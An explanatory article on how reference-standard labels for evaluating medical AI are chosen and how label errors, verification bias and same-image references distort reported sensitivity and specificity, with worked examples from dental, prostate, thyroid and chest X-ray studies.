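# Reference-standard datasets for evaluating medical AI: how experts label them, how reliable the labels are, and how label errors distort measured accuracy

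## What an accuracy figure for a medical AI is measured against

A medical AI takes in an image, a recording or a patient's record and returns an answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture or a cell is malignant. To measure its accuracy, evaluators run it on cases that already have answers from another source, usually experts, a laboratory test or a tissue sample, and count how often the answers match. The accuracy figure therefore depends on the reference answers as well as on the AI. When a reference answer is wrong, the evaluation counts a correct AI answer as an error and counts an AI answer with the same mistake as correct.

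The terms for this comparison come from older research on diagnostic tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist of 30 items to report in any study of diagnostic accuracy, defines the main ones. The index test is the test under evaluation, here the AI. The target condition is the disease, finding or state that the index test should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for deciding whether a person has that condition, such as a biopsy, a period of follow-up, a panel of specialists, or a fixed combination of these. *STARD 2015* uses "gold standard" only for an error-free reference standard.

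A label is the reference standard's answer for one case, and a labeller is the person or program that assigns it. A reader is a clinician whose performance is compared with the AI's.

### The two-by-two table

A small example comes from the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which the US Food and Drug Administration wrote for companies seeking clearance or approval of a diagnostic device. Suppose 220 people each undergo both the index test and the reference standard. The reference standard finds the condition in 51 of them and rules it out in 169. Crossing the two sets of results gives four cells:

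| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index test positive | 44 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) | 45 |
| Index test negative | 7 (false negatives) | 168 (true negatives) | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 44 of 51 (86.3%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative, here 168 of 169 (99.4%). Prevalence is the share of the whole group with the condition, here 51 of 220 (23.2%).

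Evaluators report sensitivity and specificity as a pair because a single overall percentage can make a useless test look accurate. A test that returned "negative" for all 220 people would be right for 169 of them (76.8%) but would miss everyone who had the condition. The problem grows as the condition gets rarer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses AI that classifies plasma cells in bone marrow, which doctors count to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells on a slide, so a program that never recognised one would still classify 85 to 99% of cells correctly.

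Prevalence affects how much to trust a positive result. Sensitivity uses only the left column of the table and specificity only the right, so adding extra cases with the condition (enrichment) does not in itself change either figure. It does raise the share of positive results that are correct, which is 44 of 45, or 97.8%, in the table. If the same test were given to 10,000 people of whom 1% have the condition, it would find about 86 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flag about 59 of the other 9,900, so only about 60% of its positive results would be correct. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also differ between settings, as Bossuyt and colleagues point out, because they depend on how patients present and which tests they have already had.

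The figures also carry sampling error. The sensitivity of 86.3% is based on only 51 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 74.3% to 93.2%. More cases would narrow that interval but would not reduce bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that if researchers repeat a study many times, random error balances out but bias remains. Errors in the reference standard are a source of bias, so a larger dataset with the same faulty labelling gives a more precise estimate that is still wrong.

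Some results fit neither row because the index test gives no clear answer. Suppose this happens for ten further people who have the condition. Sensitivity stays at 86.3% if evaluators drop them, falls to 72.1% (44 of 61) if they count them as misses, and rises to 88.5% (54 of 61) if they count them as detections. The FDA advises against dropping such cases and suggests, as one option, reporting both of the other figures. Pavlou and colleagues favour the conservative count, which treats every unclear result as an error. They cite a pooled analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries in which that count gave an area under the curve (a summary of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for other ways of handling unclear results. The reference standard can also fail to settle a case. Such an indeterminate case belongs in neither column, because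 evaluators would be guessing if they assigned it to one.

### Why "reference standard" replaced "ground truth"

AI developers usually call their labels "ground truth". Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, asked authors to stop using the term, after a survey in which 72 panel members completed both rounds. They trace it to meteorology, where it means observations made on the ground instead of by remote sensing. A doctor who labels a scan can seldom observe the disease so directly, and the label may be uncertain. They also reject "gold standard" and prefer "reference standard", partly because STARD already used it.

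Experts sometimes get cases wrong. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists err in 3 to 5% of day-to-day work and that their readings differ in nearly 25% of cases on certain tasks. For some diseases, the method of confirming a diagnosis is itself in doubt. Doctors have traditionally confirmed endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, by surgery, with or without examining the tissue under a microscope. *The problem with the ‘truth’* describes known limits to both approaches and says it is clinically unclear what the gold standard now is.

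"Reference standard" refers to the same thing as the older term. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Chen, Mermel and Liu, 2021), a comment from researchers at Google Health, treats the two terms as equivalent in its abstract. The advantage of "reference standard" is that it leaves open how good the standard is.

### Accuracy and agreement

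Some comparators, such as an older product or one doctor's opinion, are not reference standards. When a company compares its new test with one of these, the FDA recommends reporting the results as positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity, although the calculations are the same. If the columns of the table above came from an older test, 86.3% would be the new test's positive percent agreement with that test, and the table would not show how often either test was right.

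The agreement between two tests depends on which one is used as the reference. The new test is positive in 44 of the 51 people whom the older test calls positive (86.3%), but the older test is positive in 44 of the 45 whom the new test calls positive (97.8%), so a report has to state which figure it means. Agreement also doesn't measure correctness. Two tests can match closely because both miss the same patients, and they can disagree because the new one is better.

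Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, distinguish two probabilities for AI that detects inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. Let D = 1 mean that the patient has the disease, H = 1 that a human labeller sees it on the image, and M = 1 that the model returns a positive result. A study that uses the human's labels estimates P(M = 1 | H = 1), the probability that the model is positive when the labeller is. The titles of such studies usually imply that they measure P(M = 1 | D = 1), the probability that the model is positive when the disease is present. The first can substitute for the second only if the labeller's reading matches the disease. Gitau makes the same point about a model that scores 94%. The score measures agreement with one group's consensus, and the share of cases in which the model is clinically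 right may be different.

The FDA leaves it to opinion and practice in the medical, laboratory and regulatory community to determine whether a comparator counts as a reference standard. It accepts that an expert panel can construct one if the panel works independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects specimens. Chen and colleagues accept a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. Under either position, a developer could report "sensitivity" against a panel that read the same scans as the AI. When the claim concerns disease, Alkhattab and Bokhary would call that figure concordance with expert reading. Their rule is better for anyone who has to use the figure, because it prevents reviewers from pooling numbers that measure different things, and it places no burden on the developer.

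### Three properties of a reference standard

Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish three properties of a reference standard, which people often call "good" or "weak" without saying in what respect. A reference standard is independent if whoever determined it had no access to the data the AI receives. It is accurate if it comes close to the patient's true state. It has construct validity if its label names the condition the developer says the AI detects.

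A reference is not independent when a dentist labels the same image that the AI receives (a same-image reference), because both will miss a lesion that does not show on the X-ray. A reference is inaccurate when researchers check chest CT for COVID-19 against a single PCR test, which can miss early infections, so some correct CT findings count as false alarms. A reference lacks construct validity when the label records a dark area at the tip of a tooth root but the developer claims to detect apical periodontitis. In one series, 5.6% of 1,611 such lesions were of a different kind, as were 42.4% of 236 in a series of surgical biopsies.

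Specialists who read a three-dimensional dental scan without seeing the flat X-ray provide an independent but imperfect reference for an AI that reads the X-ray. Such scans detected 89% of the diseased roots that tissue sections confirmed in human cadavers and 91% in dogs. A reference made from the same image is adequate when the target condition is itself a finding in the image. For example, if a developer claims only that an AI marks dark areas on X-rays, experts marking the same X-rays are a fair comparator. The developer therefore has to define the claim before choosing the reference.

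Blinding labellers to the AI's output prevents incorporation bias, in which that output influences the labels. But the labellers and the AI still work from the same image, so they will tend to make errors on the same cases. These shared errors disappear only when the reference uses information the AI did not have.

Authors can complete every item on a reporting checklist and still use reference labels made from the same images the AI reads. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* reports that 13 of 16 guidance documents require authors to define the reference standard or describe the labelling. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025), the most recent general checklist for diagnostic AI, adds 18 new or modified items to STARD. Yet Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed five checklists, including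 CLAIM and STARD-AI, and found no item on whether the labels came from information independent of the index test.

### Labels and tags

A tag is any recorded attribute of a case other than its label, such as a lesion's location or severity, the image quality, the case's difficulty, or the patient's age group. Whether an attribute is a tag or a label depends on what the AI is claimed to do. For example, lesion size is a tag if the AI detects lesions and a label if it measures them.

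Tags such as lesion size let evaluators break one score into parts, which can differ widely. In one evaluation that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, an AI found 33.6% of dental lesions smaller than a millimetre and at least 80% of those between 1 and 5 millimetres, judged against two dentists' readings of the same scans. A single sensitivity figure for that AI would depend heavily on the share of lesions under a millimetre in the dataset. Only 7 of the 44 studies in their review broke results down by lesion size, and 7 by region of the mouth.

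Under the STARD checklist, authors should report how severe the disease was in patients who had it, and which other diagnoses applied to those who did not. These details matter because it is much easier for an AI to separate advanced cancer from healthy tissue than early cancer from a benign growth that resembles it.

### Training labels and validation labels

Developers use training labels to teach a model, with software adjusting it case by case so that its outputs come closer to the labels. They then use validation labels to score the finished model on cases that played no part in training. Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" for an intermediate step in which they tune the model, so Tejani and colleagues recommend "internal testing" for scoring on held-back cases from the same source and "external testing" for scoring on cases from elsewhere, such as another hospital. In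 the clinical sense, validation labels are the labels for either kind of test.

An error in a training label often does little harm, because each case shifts the model only slightly and the effects of random errors largely cancel out, while those of correct labels add up. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports that one classifier reached 89.8% accuracy on tissue images despite random errors in half the labels, while the best rival reached 58.0%. This is possible because there are several tissue types, so the correct type can still be the most common label for each kind of image. If the only choices were yes and no, flipping half the labels at random would leave nothing to learn. The results were less favourable when the errors fell mainly on ambiguous images, as clinicians' errors tend to. Such errors follow a pattern in the images, which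 a model can learn.

Label errors do not cancel out in testing, because evaluators compare each answer with its label and a wrong label produces a wrong mark. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, a study of software that picks out medical terms in Japanese case reports, includes a re-check of 200 test cases. In eight of them (4%), at least one label needed correction, mostly because the labeller had left out a term or misplaced its boundaries. A program that handled all 200 perfectly would have lost marks on those eight, and the paper acknowledges that its scores may be slightly too low. Random errors in validation labels therefore lower a good AI's score every time anyone runs the test, while errors that the AI shares with the labellers raise it.

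Researchers who study faulty training labels keep the test labels clean, because otherwise they could not measure how much the errors harm the model. *GreenRFM* (2026) flipped anywhere from none to all of the confirmed training labels of a radiology model, then scored every version on the same clean test set. *Weakly supervised regression enables interpretable tumor detection in whole-slide histopathology* randomly shifted the tumour percentages recorded in the training labels by up to 50 percentage points and left the test labels unchanged.

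Systematic errors are worse because they can go unnoticed in both training and validation. If doctors have long underdiagnosed a disease in one group of patients, a model trained on their records will learn to do the same, and its missed diagnoses will be counted as correct when checked against validation labels from the same records. *TRIAGE* warns that a model can look accurate for a group because it reproduces past clinical bias. A team with limited expert time should therefore spend it on the validation labels first and, if possible, draw them from a better source than the training labels.

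Building a validation dataset follows a rough order. The team chooses the evidence that will decide each label, selects the cases and the experts, and writes the labelling instructions. Once the experts have labelled the cases, the team measures how much they agree and combines their opinions into one label per case. It then works out how the remaining label errors affect the measured accuracy, and corrects the accuracy figure where the data allow. AI can do part of the labelling or search for mistakes in it. If the study compares the AI with clinicians, the team also needs a fair way to score both when the experts disagree. Finally, the team documents the dataset so that other people can judge the labels.

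## Choosing the evidence that decides the label

A condition often has several reference standards. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, describe a hierarchy of these standards in which the higher levels cost more and may not be widely available, while the lower levels may be less accurate. They advise developers to test an AI against a rigorous standard that correlates with patient outcomes.

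A more accurate test gives better labels, but it is usually done on fewer patients, and they are seldom typical. If a team requires biopsies, for example, its labels will be more accurate, but they will cover people whom doctors already suspected of having the disease. Experts can label every patient by reading the same image given to the AI, but their labels will omit whatever the image does not show.

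### The options

| Evidence | In its favour | Against it | Who is often left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue (biopsy or surgical specimen) | Shows the disease itself | Invasive; a needle can miss the lesion | People who look healthy or are unfit for surgery |
| A better imaging test | Independent of the weaker image; suitable for people with and without the disease | Cost, sometimes radiation; makes its own errors | Patients of hospitals without the scanner |
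| Later outcome | Can reveal disease that every test missed at the time | Takes months or years; new disease can appear meanwhile | People who drop out of follow-up |
| Composite of tests | Usable when no single test is good enough | More tests can mean more errors | Anyone who did not have all the tests |
| Routine clinical reports | Cheap; already exist in large numbers | Doctors write them for patient care, often from the image the AI reads | People with poor access to care |
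| Expert reading of the same image | Possible for every case | Shares the blind spots of the image | Nobody who has the image |

Even tissue evidence varies in quality. After prostate surgery, pathologists can examine the whole gland, but *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a validation study of AI that reads MRI scans from several hospitals, notes that only men with intermediate-risk cancer who are fit enough have the operation. Needle biopsy covers more men but samples much less of the gland. For some conditions, researchers can rarely get tissue from living patients. Alkhattab and Bokhary found only one systematic review of how well X-rays detect disease around tooth roots when judged against tissue, and all seven of its eligible studies used cadavers.

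A better imaging test is often the practical compromise. In dentistry this is usually cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional X-ray scan of the jaw. It costs more than a flat X-ray and exposes the patient to more radiation, so dentists do not order it for everyone. Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci (2025), in *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs*, reused scans from four earlier clinical trials at a London hospital trust. Those trials scanned patients under a research protocol, whatever the X-ray looked like, which avoided selecting patients because their X-rays were suspicious. The dataset was still narrow, because every tooth was due for root canal treatment and 96% were molars.

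Later outcomes matter most in screening, where most people test negative and are not biopsied. Researchers can use a cancer registry to see which of them were later diagnosed. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, reports that only seven did this. The other six counted only cancers that screening had detected, so a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed could not count against either.

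The length of follow-up also changes measured accuracy. Pavlou and colleagues describe a review of MRI for early multiple sclerosis in which average follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years. The shorter studies tended to overstate sensitivity and understate specificity, presumably because some patients whose scans were rightly positive had not yet developed the illness. Labelling by outcome can also test a different ability from the one the developer wanted to measure. Two studies of dental AI labelled pre-treatment X-rays by whether the treatment had succeeded three or nine years later. Those labels are independent of the X-ray, but they test whether the AI can predict healing rather than whether it can find a current lesion.

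A composite reference standard applies a fixed rule to several imperfect tests, such as counting a patient as having the disease if any test is positive. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* shows that adding tests can make the composite less accurate. For example, in a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, each test might detect 80% of cases and wrongly flag 5% of healthy people, with errors independent between tests. One test would then mislabel 65 patients, with 20 missed cases and 45 false alarms. Under the "any positive" rule, two tests would mislabel about 92 patients and four would mislabel about 167. Each extra test finds fewer new cases but keeps adding false alarms, and with four tests more than 60% of the positive labels are wrong. If the rule instead requires every test to be positive, each added test causes more real cases to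 be missed.

The alternative to a fixed rule is panel diagnosis, in which a group of experts looks at the results of several tests and agrees on a final diagnosis for each patient. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed this method in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. Unlike a fixed rule, a panel can discount a result that makes no sense in context, but a different panel might weigh the same results differently.

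Routine records are a convenient source of labels because they already exist and software can extract the labels from them. Records of decisions about care, rather than diagnoses, need particular caution. Drukker and colleagues give the example of an AI that predicts which patients need intensive care, with admission as the label. If a hospital admits some groups of patients more readily than others, the label contains that bias, which has the same effect as the underdiagnosis described earlier.

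### When only some patients get the strong test

Verification bias arises when the index test's result, or something related to it, affects who receives the reference standard, and evaluators then calculate accuracy from those patients alone. This form is called partial verification. Suppose an AI reads scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. It finds 80 of the cancers and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors biopsy everyone the AI flagged and one in ten of the rest:

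| | Cancer | No cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI positive, biopsy | 80 | 90 |
| AI negative, biopsy | 2 | 81 |
| AI negative, no biopsy | 18 | 729 |

The AI's true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 90%. Evaluators who see only the first two rows would report a sensitivity of 97.6% (80 of 82) and a specificity of 47.4% (81 of 171), because the third row contains most of the cancers the AI missed and most of the healthy patients it correctly cleared.

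Kotan and Evren (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*, asked ChatGPT to assess ultrasound images of 1,009 thyroid nodules, lumps in the thyroid gland that are usually harmless. Doctors had sampled every nodule with a fine needle, but only 73 nodules had a final tissue diagnosis, because only those patients had surgery. ChatGPT rated all 48 cancers among the 73 as high risk, a sensitivity of 100%. It also rated 773 nodules with benign needle results as low risk, and few of those patients would have had surgery. If 1% of the 773 were malignant, ChatGPT would have missed about eight cancers, and its sensitivity would be about 86%. Kotan and Evren warn that their estimates apply only to the surgical group. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review covering thyroid nodules with unclear needle results,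 found that this problem, partial verification, was the most frequent source of bias in the studies it included.

Studies of prostate MRI often assume that patients without a biopsy are healthy, to avoid dropping them from the dataset. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, 46% of patients had no biopsy. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of ten studies, marked down one study for making this assumption. *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency* also made it and calls it a common limitation. If the radiologist misses a cancer and the patient has no biopsy, the dataset labels the patient "no cancer". The evaluators then count a correct answer if the AI also misses the cancer, and a false alarm if the AI finds it.

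To address this, the prostate study emphasises the comparison between the AI and the radiologists over the absolute accuracy of either. This only partly solves the problem, because the biopsies targeted lesions that radiologists had identified. A biopsy could confirm a cancer that only the radiologist saw, but a cancer that only the AI saw would usually go unconfirmed, which favours the radiologists in the comparison. *Diagnostic performance of a fully automated AI algorithm for lesion detection* made the opposite choice and included only the 272 patients who had a tissue diagnosis. This gives better labels but few negative scans, so the dataset provides little evidence of how the AI would handle the many men whose scans are clear.

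Differential verification means that some patients get one reference standard and the rest get another. In PI-CAI, a study of AI for prostate MRI, 59% of men with negative scans had no biopsy, and the researchers relied on two years of follow-up for the negative cases. A slow-growing cancer could easily go undetected for two years, so a "no cancer" label is less certain for those men than for men with a negative biopsy. According to Pavlou and colleagues, accuracy looks too high when people with positive results get the better test and people with negative results get a weaker one. Other arrangements can make accuracy look too high or too low.

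An older study of lung scans for blood clots shows the size of the effect. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the standard X-ray examination of the lung arteries, and the other 74 had no sign of a clot over the next year. The scans were correct for 91% of the 57 patients, or for 96% of all 131 if the other 74 are counted as free of clots. The investigators thought the true figure lay between the two, probably closer to 96%.

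Incorporation bias arises when the index test's result forms part of the reference standard. Suppose a hospital already uses an AI that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays, and a developer evaluates that AI against the discharge diagnosis. The doctors who made the diagnosis saw the flag, and some of them will have relied on it, so the AI is partly being compared with its own output. Its measured sensitivity and specificity are both too high as a result. The same can happen with a composite or a panel that uses the AI's output.

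One remedy for verification bias is a 1983 formula by Begg and Greenes that gives more weight to the few test-negative patients who received the reference standard. In the example above, each biopsied AI-negative patient counts as ten, so the 2 missed cancers become 20 and the 81 correct negatives become 810, which restores the true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. In a study of heart scans cited by Pavlou and colleagues, the correction lowered sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised specificity from 13% to 67%.

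The formula works only if the chance of verification depended solely on the test result and other recorded facts. Its estimates are also unstable when there are few verified misses. If chance had put one missed cancer among the biopsied patients instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 89%, and with three it would have been 73%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study of this weakness, suggests planning in advance to give the reference standard to a random sample of people with negative results. The Catalog of Bias entry *Verification bias* also recommends a random sample and urges caution with the formulas. Some people with no sign of disease would then undergo an unnecessary procedure, so this approach suits a scan or a blood test much better than a biopsy.

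### An audit of dental AI

Verification bias concerns patients who never had a strong test, but in some fields hardly any study uses one. In an audit published in October 2026, Alkhattab and Bokhary examined studies of AI that detects apical periodontitis, inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. They searched PubMed in August and September 2026 and found 44 eligible studies. They recorded the sentence in each methods section that described where the labels came from.

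| Source of the labels | AI reads flat X-rays | AI reads cone-beam CT | All studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People reading the same image | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| Impossible to determine | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cone-beam CT used to check the X-ray | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tissue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Later treatment outcome | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixture of same-image reading and other information | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 33 | 11 | 44 |

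In 34 of the 44 studies (77%), the labels came from the same image the AI read or from an undisclosed source. Only six studies had an independent reference suited to detecting current disease. None of the 11 studies of AI that reads cone-beam CT had an independent reference.

These proportions describe the 44 studies and may not hold for the whole field. Alkhattab and Bokhary did not register a protocol, and they coded the studies in a single pass with help from an AI model. They checked each classification themselves, but no second person coded the studies independently. Five of the studies also shared a labelling platform or some of the same researchers. These limitations seem unlikely to overturn a result of 34 out of 44, particularly as 33 of those papers state that people labelled the same images.

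How much this matters depends on how much disease an X-ray shows. The best evidence comes from a study of 67 teeth in human cadavers, in which several raters read the images without knowing the results and researchers then examined the tissue. A single digital X-ray had a sensitivity of 0.27, so raters found about a quarter of the diseased roots. A single film X-ray had a sensitivity of 0.16. Adding a second digital X-ray from another angle raised sensitivity to 0.38, while cone-beam CT reached the 0.89 given earlier. A larger study of 1,508 teeth in living patients used cone-beam CT as the reference and found that X-rays had a sensitivity of 0.55.

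X-rays are more likely to miss small lesions. In a computer simulation built from a scan of a jaw, lesions confined to the spongy inner bone were invisible on X-rays if they were smaller than 1 mm at the front teeth, 2 mm at the premolars or 3 mm at the molars. Labels made from X-rays will therefore leave out small lesions and early disease, however careful the labellers are.

### One platform against two reference standards

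Two evaluations of the commercial platform Diagnocat reported very different sensitivities. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Periapical Periodontitis* (Issa, Jaber and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 20 X-rays showing 60 teeth, with labels from a specialist and a trainee who read the same X-rays. The AI found 12 of 13 diseased teeth, a sensitivity of 92.3%. Allihaibi and colleagues tested it on X-rays of 339 teeth, with labels from two specialists who read cone-beam CT scans without seeing the X-ray results. The AI found 58 of 121 diseased teeth, or 47.9%. Two other specialists who read the same X-rays as the AI found 79, or 65.3%.

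Alkhattab and Bokhary, who offer the pair as an illustration, caution that the two evaluations also differed in sample size, design, patients and conditions, so the reference standard cannot explain the whole gap. The evaluations also defined disease differently. Issa and colleagues counted any tooth that scored above the healthy grade on a five-point scale as diseased, while Allihaibi and colleagues required a dark area at least twice as wide as the normal gap around the root.

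The published counts allow a cleaner comparison, because Allihaibi and colleagues had both kinds of reading for the same teeth. Their X-ray readers called 84 teeth diseased, and the AI agreed on 57 of them. If the study had used those readings as its labels, the AI's sensitivity would have been 68% instead of 47.9%. The choice of reference standard therefore explains about 20 percentage points of the gap between 47.9% and 92.3%. The other 24 points have some other cause, possibly chance, since the 95% confidence interval around 12 out of 13 runs from 64% to nearly 100%.

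A weak reference can also make an AI look worse than it is. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detecting periapical lesions* (Albochi, Kamel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same platform on cone-beam CT scans of 177 teeth. Measured against a person's reading of flat X-rays, the AI's specificity was 71.4%, because it flagged 32 teeth that the X-ray reader had called healthy. Specialists who read the CT scans found lesions in 27 of those 32. Measured against the specialists' readings, specificity rose to 93.4%, and sensitivity was 84.2%. However, the AI and the specialists read the same scans, so these two figures are not independent evidence of accuracy.

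### What a same-image score might mean for disease

Alkhattab and Bokhary use a formula to ask what a same-image score would imply about disease if the AI simply behaved as its labels do:

Se_true = Se_AI × Se_H + (1 − Sp_AI) × (1 − Se_H)

Se_true is the AI's sensitivity to the disease itself. Se_AI and Sp_AI are its reported sensitivity and specificity against the human labels, and Se_H is the labellers' sensitivity to the disease. The formula divides the diseased roots into those the labellers found and those they missed. It assumes that the AI detects the first group at its reported sensitivity and the second at its false-alarm rate.

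Suppose an AI has a reported sensitivity of 0.90 and a reported specificity of 0.98, measured against labellers who find 27% of disease. Of 1,000 diseased roots, the labellers find 270, and the AI flags 90% of those, or 243. It also flags 2% of the 730 they miss, or about 15. The AI therefore detects about 258 of the 1,000, a sensitivity of roughly 0.26. If the labellers' sensitivity were 0.55, the figure from living patients, the AI's would be about 0.50.

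Using this calculation to correct a published score would be a mistake. The second assumption, that the AI does no better than its false-alarm rate on lesions the labellers missed, may be wrong in either direction. An AI that detects faint patterns in the X-ray that people overlook would score higher than 0.26, while one that missed all 730 of these lesions would score 0.24. A same-image study cannot distinguish between these cases, because it has no record of the lesions its labellers missed. The result also depends heavily on Se_H, which is itself uncertain. A later section gives the general formulas for errors in the reference standard, including cases in which the reported figure is too low.

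The counts from Allihaibi and colleagues allow one check of the formula. Against the X-ray readings, the AI's sensitivity would have been 0.68 and its specificity 0.96, and the readers' own sensitivity against cone-beam CT was 0.65. From these figures, the formula predicts a sensitivity of 0.46 for the AI against cone-beam CT, and the measured value was 0.48. The prediction was close because the AI found only one of the 42 diseased teeth that the readers had missed. Allihaibi and colleagues suggest that the AI missed the same teeth because it learned from X-rays that experts had marked. The check covers one product and one set of teeth, and it was possible only because the study had cone-beam CT scans, which most studies lack.

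### When the same image is enough

Labels made from the same image the AI sees can still be suitable when the target condition is itself visible in that image. In endoscopy, doctors pass a camera into the gut. If the AI's task is to mark polyps (growths on the gut lining) that appear in a video frame, experienced endoscopists marking the same frames are a suitable reference. The developer can then claim that the AI finds visible polyps, but not that it finds every polyp in the bowel, because some stay hidden behind folds. If the task is to tell whether a polyp is precancerous, the label should come from a pathologist, because the diagnosis depends on the polyp's cells.

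Parkash, Siddiqui and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting gastrointestinal luminal pathologies*, pooled studies labelled by experts and studies labelled from tissue. AI had a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 93.3% against expert labels, and 79.8% and 97.6% against tissue labels. These pooled figures do not show how much the reference standard matters in endoscopy. The 95% interval around the 79.8% sensitivity runs from 38.2% to 96.2%, so the true value could be higher than the expert-labelled figure. The tasks also differed, as the AI in many of the tissue-labelled studies had to judge whether a polyp was precancerous, which is harder than spotting it. Isolating the effect of the reference standard would take a study that scored the same AI on the same polyps against both references.

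The thyroid study contains both kinds of target in one dataset. The categories in TI-RADS, an American scoring system for thyroid nodules, depend entirely on features visible on ultrasound, such as a nodule's shape and margins. Experts applying the rules to the same images could label the category well, but not whether the nodule is cancer. Kotan and Evren could compare the AI only with the category a radiologist had assigned in routine practice. The AI put 22.5% of nodules in the higher-risk categories, and the radiologists put 75% there. Kotan and Evren sensibly treated this as disagreement without deciding who was right.

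A clinic testing for malaria needs to know whether the patient is infected. Manual microscopy can miss an infection because technicians overlook parasites, even though the parasites are visible on the slide. Most studies of AI that reads slides still use manual microscopy as the reference, according to *AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories*, a review of AI for small clinics. The review warns that the AI's measured accuracy may be too high or too low as a result.

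### When the strong test cannot reach everyone

Requiring every dental AI to be tested against cone-beam CT would improve the labels but narrow the range of patients they come from. Alkhattab and Bokhary could identify the first author's country for 39 of the audited studies, and none came from sub-Saharan Africa or a low-income country. People there are also among the least likely to have access to the scanners. Drukker and colleagues describe the same problem in medical imaging generally, where well-equipped regions produce most of the data and an AI built on those data may perform worse elsewhere.

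Alkhattab and Bokhary suggest ways to avoid scanning everybody. A team can give the strong test to a subsample and correct the estimate statistically, or it can calculate how the result would change if the labels contained plausible errors. It can also keep graded or probabilistic labels instead of labeling each case yes or no. If it can't do any of these, it can state that it claims only agreement with expert reading.

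Of these, the subsample gives the most information for the money, provided that the team selects it by a known rule. The rule can give some cases a higher chance of selection than others, which helps because missed disease is rare among cases that both the AI and the labellers call healthy, and a simple random sample of those cases will find very little of it. A team could instead test one in two of the cases on which the AI was nearly undecided and one in twenty of the clear negatives, then count each tested case as two or twenty, respectively. The team should also tag each label with the evidence that decided it, so that evaluators can report accuracy separately for the cases with the stronger reference.

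## Selecting cases and experts, and writing the labelling instructions

Once a team has decided what evidence will determine each label, it has to choose the cases, recruit people to label them and tell those people what each answer means. A chest X-ray benchmark from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) is a useful example because its builders published enough detail to show where these choices go wrong.

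*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for testing AI models that read X-rays. The team started with 13,735 examinations and the radiologists' original reports. The language model GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from the reports, and a second model matched them to a list of 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The team then drew 1,000 examinations, each from a different patient, and had three radiologists check the suggested findings for each one. At least two of the three agreed completely on 381 examinations. The team chose 200 of those, published 100, and left the other 100 with the RSNA, which uses them to test models privately.

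### Which cases to include

The dataset should contain patients like those on whom doctors will use the AI, with the same range of disease severity and the same look-alike conditions. The simplest way to get this is consecutive sampling, in which the team includes every eligible patient over some period, so that nobody picks who goes in.

Consecutive sampling requires a lot of labelling when the condition is rare. If 1% of patients have it, the team must label 10,000 people to find 100 positive cases. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images, says that a test under actual clinical conditions may be impractical at very low prevalence. The usual solution is enrichment, which raises the proportion of positive cases in the dataset. From those 10,000 patients, a team might take all 100 positive cases and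 a random one in 11 of the 9,900 negative ones, for a dataset of 1,000. If it records those fractions, it can weight the negative cases accordingly, as in the previous section, and estimate how likely a positive result is to be correct in practice.

Enrichment leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged only if the selected positive and negative cases are each typical of their group. Even then, it shifts the measured values if some labels are wrong, as a later section explains. The team must select cases before it has final labels, so it relies on a provisional sign of disease, such as the original report. Cases whose disease the report missed are then grouped with the negatives.

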